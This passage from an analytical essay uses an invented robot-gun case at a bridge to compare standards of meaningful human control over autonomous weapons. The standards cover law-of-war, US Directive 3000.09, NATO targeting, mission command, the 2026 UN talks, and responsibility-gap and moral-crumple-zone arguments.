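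Unaided crews may have no more time than this operator. A defender of Sharkey could reply that such crews have at least noticed the target themselves and seen what is around it. The strength of this reply depends on what the robot's operator has seen.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, as Liu and Xu explain, people are responsible for an action if it came from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions for a whole system, including its software, its operators and the organisation around them, and do not require a person to approve each attack.

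**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. One way to test it is to change a relevant fact and ask whether the result would change. At the bridge, an inspector could ask:

- Would the gun still have fired if the man had been carrying a fishing rod?
- Would it have fired if he had raised his hands in the third second?
- Would it have fired if a child had been walking behind him?

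If the system would have fired in all three situations, it was not tracking the reasons against shooting, even though a person pressed the button. An autonomous weapon that reliably held its fire in all three would meet this condition better.

**Tracing** requires at least one person who designed or used the system to understand what it can do, what effects it might have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An operator who knows only that the aid scored 95 per cent on a firing range may not qualify. An engineer may not qualify either if they know that the software confuses long objects with rifles but don't know that the army has sent it to a river where people fish.

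These conditions explain why a button press is not enough, but they are hard to apply. The commander has a reason to hold the bridge, the soldiers to want protection, and the man not to be shot. Someone has to decide how the system should respond when these reasons conflict. Testing is also difficult, because nobody can stage every situation that might give a good reason not to fire.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

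American policy avoids the word "control". The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not say what level is appropriate. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the American mission to the UN said in 2016 that this omission was deliberate because the right level varies with the situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for repeating the phrase from the directive's 2012 version without clarifying it.

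Some officials, like Testa, have nevertheless thought that the directive requires a person in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects a colonel who said so in 2021.

Other parts of the directive are more specific:

- The screen must make clear what the operator has to do and what the system will do, and trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
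- The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. Otherwise it must stop or get further input from the operator.
- Everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.
- Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding.

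Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior approvals. Nor do supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed robots against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. An American ground robot could therefore shoot down drones by itself without these approvals, but one that selected people as targets by itself would need them.

The gun at the bridge is semi-autonomous because the operator has chosen this man as the target. Its design would probably comply with the directive if the army had tested it realistically and the screen was clear. The directive sets no minimum time or picture quality. But the operator must still obey the law of war, so a particular shot can be unlawful even if the weapon complies with the directive.

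The classification might change if the operator had instead approved "anyone armed who approaches tonight". A semi-autonomous weapon may engage a specific target group, and the department's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security suggests that a group as broad as any hostile soldier may not be specific enough. If so, the same robot would count as autonomous and need the senior approvals.

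The directive may change soon. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No new version appears to be public as of early December, although the department could have issued one without releasing it.

The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable and defines this as the ability to monitor their operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The definition covers military and intelligence AI in general, not just weapons. Someone who monitors a gun and intervenes when needed could satisfy it without approving any shots.

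A similar idea appears in targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a chapter on the future that describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". An official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements could both be true, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter is about the future.

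Congress may impose its own rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes provisions that a Senate committee approved in June, though the vote did not make them law. The provisions stress human judgement and ultimate human responsibility, but the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

### Control before the robot moves

Mark Roorda and Merel Ekelhof think the debate focuses too much on the last person to touch the weapon. In *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015), Roorda describes a cycle in which a commander sets objectives, staff develop targets and compare weapons, the commander assigns forces, a unit plans and carries out the mission, and staff assess the results. People can exercise control at each stage, for example by choosing a weapon that suits the place or by forbidding a weapon's use there.

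Ekelhof makes a similar argument in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), with the example of a fighter pilot who drops a guided bomb on coordinates that other people have chosen and checked. The pilot may never see the target. If human control were judged only by the pilot's role, an ordinary, carefully planned airstrike would appear to involve very little of it.

On this view, nobody can judge the shot at the bridge just from the four seconds. If planners had confirmed that the nearest village was empty, watched the path for several nights, kept friendly patrols away and told the operator never to fire on the basis of a label alone, they would have made many of the important judgements before the man appeared. If they had parked the robot and told the operator to hold the crossing, they would have left nearly everything to someone with four seconds and a poor picture.

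Planning helps less with facts that change. Staff had studied the place the pilot was sent to attack, but nobody knew about the man at the bridge until he appeared on camera. Planners could not have known whether he would have just decided to surrender. The more an engagement depends on a person's conduct at that moment, the less planners can control it in advance.

### Command instead of control

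Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and encourages micromanagement. They prefer to think of a robot the way a commander thinks of a subordinate unit. Their model is mission command, in which a leader explains an operation's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, then lets subordinates decide how to carry it out.

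Mission command has four functions: setting the intent, assigning roles and responsibilities, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. The order "Hold the crossing" sets only the intent. To exercise meaningful command, a commander would also have to specify who may decide to fire, what evidence they need, and when someone must check that the robot is still behaving as expected. The commander would then not need to supervise each shot.

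The comparison with a subordinate is also this proposal's weak point. Mission command depends on trust and shared understanding. A corporal can ask what an unclear order means, notice that the situation no longer fits it, and face punishment for ignoring its limits. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" on whether machines can satisfy several of mission command's principles. For now, a robot that identifies a man only by a visual pattern is a poor candidate for that trust.

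### Where the verdicts part

| Standard | Verdict on the shot | A fact that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Probably unlawful if the operator had only the picture and the label | Reliable information that the man was an enemy soldier |
| Article 36 | Too little information about why the software marked him | A display that showed the grounds and the surroundings |
| Sharkey | No time to deliberate | The operator had already watched him attack |
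| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails if a fishing rod or raised hands would have made no difference | Tests showing that the system does respond to such facts, and someone who understands its limits |
| Directive 3000.09 | The design probably complies, though the shot must also be lawful | The operator approved a broad class of people, not this man |
| Roorda and Ekelhof | Depends on the planning | Nobody had checked who uses the bridge |
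| Hepworth and colleagues | Depends on the commander's limits and monitoring | The order was only "hold the crossing" |

If the man stayed at 300 metres and the operator had 40 seconds instead of four, Sharkey's objection about time would weaken, but the standards would still not agree. The picture would still not show what the man was carrying, so the legal doubt and the failure of tracking would remain.

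The standards would differ more if the planning had been better. If planners had good evidence that only enemy soldiers could be on that path, the shot might be lawful, and Roorda and Ekelhof could conclude that humans had a good deal of control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could partly agree, because the planning would itself be a response to the reason for sparing civilians. Sharkey would still object that the operator had hardly thought about the man.

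The standards for meaningful human control differ mainly on whether earlier human judgement can replace judgement at the moment of firing. Earlier judgement works fairly well for facts that stay fixed, such as who lives nearby, but badly for facts that can change by the time the gun fires, such as whether someone is surrendering. A gun aimed at people needs a person or system that can respond to both kinds of fact.

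### Control that becomes nominal

Bode and Watts focus more on what armies do while diplomats debate the definition than on which definition is right. Drawing on their study of air defence systems, they argue that decades of automation have gradually reduced the operator's role. Each upgrade kept a person in place, so few people saw it as giving up control. Over time, this practice also influenced what states considered an acceptable human role.

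The same could happen with robot guns. In this invented sequence, a person approves every shot throughout.

| Upgrade | Operator's time per target |
|---|---|
| None: the operator finds and studies each target | 30 seconds |
| Software finds the targets | 12 seconds |
| One operator supervises three guns | 4 seconds |
| The screen brings up each target with "fire" already selected | 2 seconds |

An army could truthfully report after every software upgrade that a human had made the final decision. To find out whether human approval still screened out mistakes, it would have to compare how often operators approve right and wrong labels. Suppose software labels 1,000 people as targets, 100 of them wrongly. An operator who approves 95 per cent of the right labels and 20 per cent of the wrong ones approves 875 targets, of which 20, or 2.3 per cent, are wrong. One who approves 98 per cent of the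 right labels and 95 per cent of the wrong ones approves 977, of which 95, or 9.7 per cent, are wrong. With no operator, 10 per cent would be wrong, so the second operator's control is almost entirely nominal.

Such a decline might go unnoticed under American rules. The directive requires a new senior review when an approved autonomous weapon changes substantially, but a gun that needs an operator's approval for each target does not go through that review. Testing and monitoring would have to reveal the decline instead.

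There is some reason to doubt that they would. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after it was deployed, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office responsible for teaching the Pentagon's guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts. Some projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still plan for monitoring.

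Bode and Watts's evidence is only partly comparable to ground robots because it comes from weapons that often have to stop missiles within seconds. An army has more choice about how fast its robots must fire at people. Small steps can also be improvements. Software that finds targets may at first give the operator better information, and an army can stop there instead of assigning more guns to each operator.

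### The UN talks

States are discussing rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or cannot be directed at particular targets. Its members decide by consensus, so a few can block a proposal. Hepworth and colleagues report that during the talks the expert group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". National policies also vary. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australia's coalition partners use three official formulas.

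In early September 2026, 128 states in the expert group agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, although it was not published at first, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained (Fakti.bg, *UN begins debate on “killer robots”*). Supporters of a treaty wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027.

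Early on 21 November, at the end of a five-day conference in Geneva, the convention's members agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument. The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop", as the conference president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

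Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported that Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol.

Even a strong treaty might not affect most of today's armed ground robots. The UN describes the weapons under discussion as ones that identify, select and strike targets without human intervention, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) uses a similar definition. A robot whose operator approves each shot falls outside the UN's description, unless states decide that a nominal approval does not count as intervention.

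Some proposals go further. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people, which would rule out a robot gun that chose the man at the bridge by itself. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants a ban on weapons that independently select people, whether by design or in practice. The words "in practice" could extend the ban to a robot whose operator approves nearly every label.

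### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Suppose the man at the bridge was carrying a fishing rod, and the shot killed him. His family might want an apology, compensation, an explanation, or the punishment of whoever was at fault. Different people may have to answer these demands.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that with some weapons there would be nobody to blame:

1. To fight a war justly, people must be able to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
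2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army about the weapon's limits and could not predict its particular choices.
3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon's own choices, and not the commander's orders, determined whom it attacked.
4. Nobody can hold the machine responsible, because it cannot suffer punishment.
5. Using such a weapon is therefore unjust.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that adults do not fully control them but too immature to bear full responsibility.

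The argument is about weapons that choose their own targets, so it does not apply directly to the bridge case, where an operator approved the shot. That operator could have held fire, and firing despite serious doubt is a fault even with a four-second limit. But the operator would be less at fault if the unit had trained operators to trust every label or punished them for letting targets escape. Part of the responsibility gap can therefore remain when the operator's role is nominal, because the person who formally decided had little chance to decide well.

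### Elish's moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite outcome, in which people blame the operator too readily. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they could only partly control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

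One of Elish's examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A control-room light showed that a signal had been sent to close a valve, but not whether the valve had closed. It was stuck open, and the operators, not realising this, made the accident worse. The operators received much of the criticism afterwards, although the display had misled them.

A person supervising a machine can be convicted of a crime after the machine kills someone. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but the company had designed a job in which one person had to stay alert while a machine did nearly all the driving.

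The robot's operator is in a similar position. The recording would show a person pressing a button and a man falling, but not the decision to give one operator three guns. To avoid making the operator a crumple zone, an inquiry would have to establish what the operator could see and how long they had to look, whether the unit tolerated refusals, and who already knew that the software confused long objects with rifles.

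### Commanders, developers and states

Critics of the responsibility-gap argument reply that people make decisions about a weapon long before it fires. Michael Schmitt, an American expert on the law of war, argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that someone can still be responsible for an engagement that no human controls. A commander who sends a weapon somewhere knowing that it cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers there is responsible for that choice, as with any other weapon.

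The argument for holding the commander responsible is convincing when the commander knew about the risk, but less so when the approval has become outdated. In an example from Just Security, a commander approves a drone swarm's attack on a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes before the launch, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search for tanks one by one and attack unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander is responsible, because the commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists.

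Criminal law may not hold a commander responsible for a mistaken shot. The doctrine of command responsibility covers superiors who knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes and did not prevent or punish them, but it requires a crime by a subordinate. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime only if it is intentional, so an operator who honestly mistook a fishing rod for a rifle would probably not have committed one. The commander might still face military discipline for negligence.

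This part of the gap existed before targeting software. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew mistook the hospital for a Taliban-held building. The American military found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but did not consider the attack a war crime because nobody had intended to attack a hospital. It disciplined 16 people and brought no criminal charges. Although human decisions caused the attack, many people thought that nobody had properly answered for it.

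**Developers** often know best how the software fails. They are at fault if they hide a known weakness or sell an aid for untested conditions. In the United States, however, victims may find it hard to sue them. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter crash, the Supreme Court protected military contractors from some design-defect claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Disclosure therefore shifts much of the responsibility to the army, as it does in Sparrow's argument.

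**States** are in some ways the easiest to hold responsible. Under the First Additional Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must, where appropriate, pay compensation for violations. The man's family would not have to prove which officer was at fault. But a reasonable mistake may not be a violation, and relatives usually cannot sue a foreign state in an international court. After the Kunduz attack, the United States made condolence payments without accepting legal liability. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposes that states be required to pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no individual acted wilfully.

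American policy on AI does not resolve these questions. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Trump's memorandum places accountability for AI with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators. But the passage that makes commanders accountable concerns censorship, surveillance and civil liberties, and does not mention wrongful attacks.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller question whether someone must be to blame for every wrongful death. They compare autonomous weapons to other engineered products, for which society sets a tolerable failure rate. If a weapon exceeds that rate, the people who built, approved or used it may be to blame. If it stays within the limit and everyone has taken proper care, some deaths may be nobody's fault, as with some accidents on a well-built bridge.

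This conflicts with Sparrow's argument, whose first step requires someone to be responsible. The comparison with engineering also has a weakness, because people who cross a bridge usually benefit from it and live under the government that sets its safety standards, while the man with the fishing rod may have had nothing to gain from the robot and no say in the error rate the army considered tolerable.

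Most actual cases would turn on what an inquiry found.

| Finding about the man at the bridge | Who would mainly answer |
|---|---|
| The operator could see that it was a fishing rod | The operator |
| The operator could not tell, and the unit expected every label to be approved | The commander |
| The maker knew that the software mislabelled fishing rods and did not disclose it | The maker |
| The army knew, but did not warn its operators | The officials who approved its use |
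| Everyone took proper care, and the error was within the tested rate | Perhaps no individual, though the state could still compensate the family |
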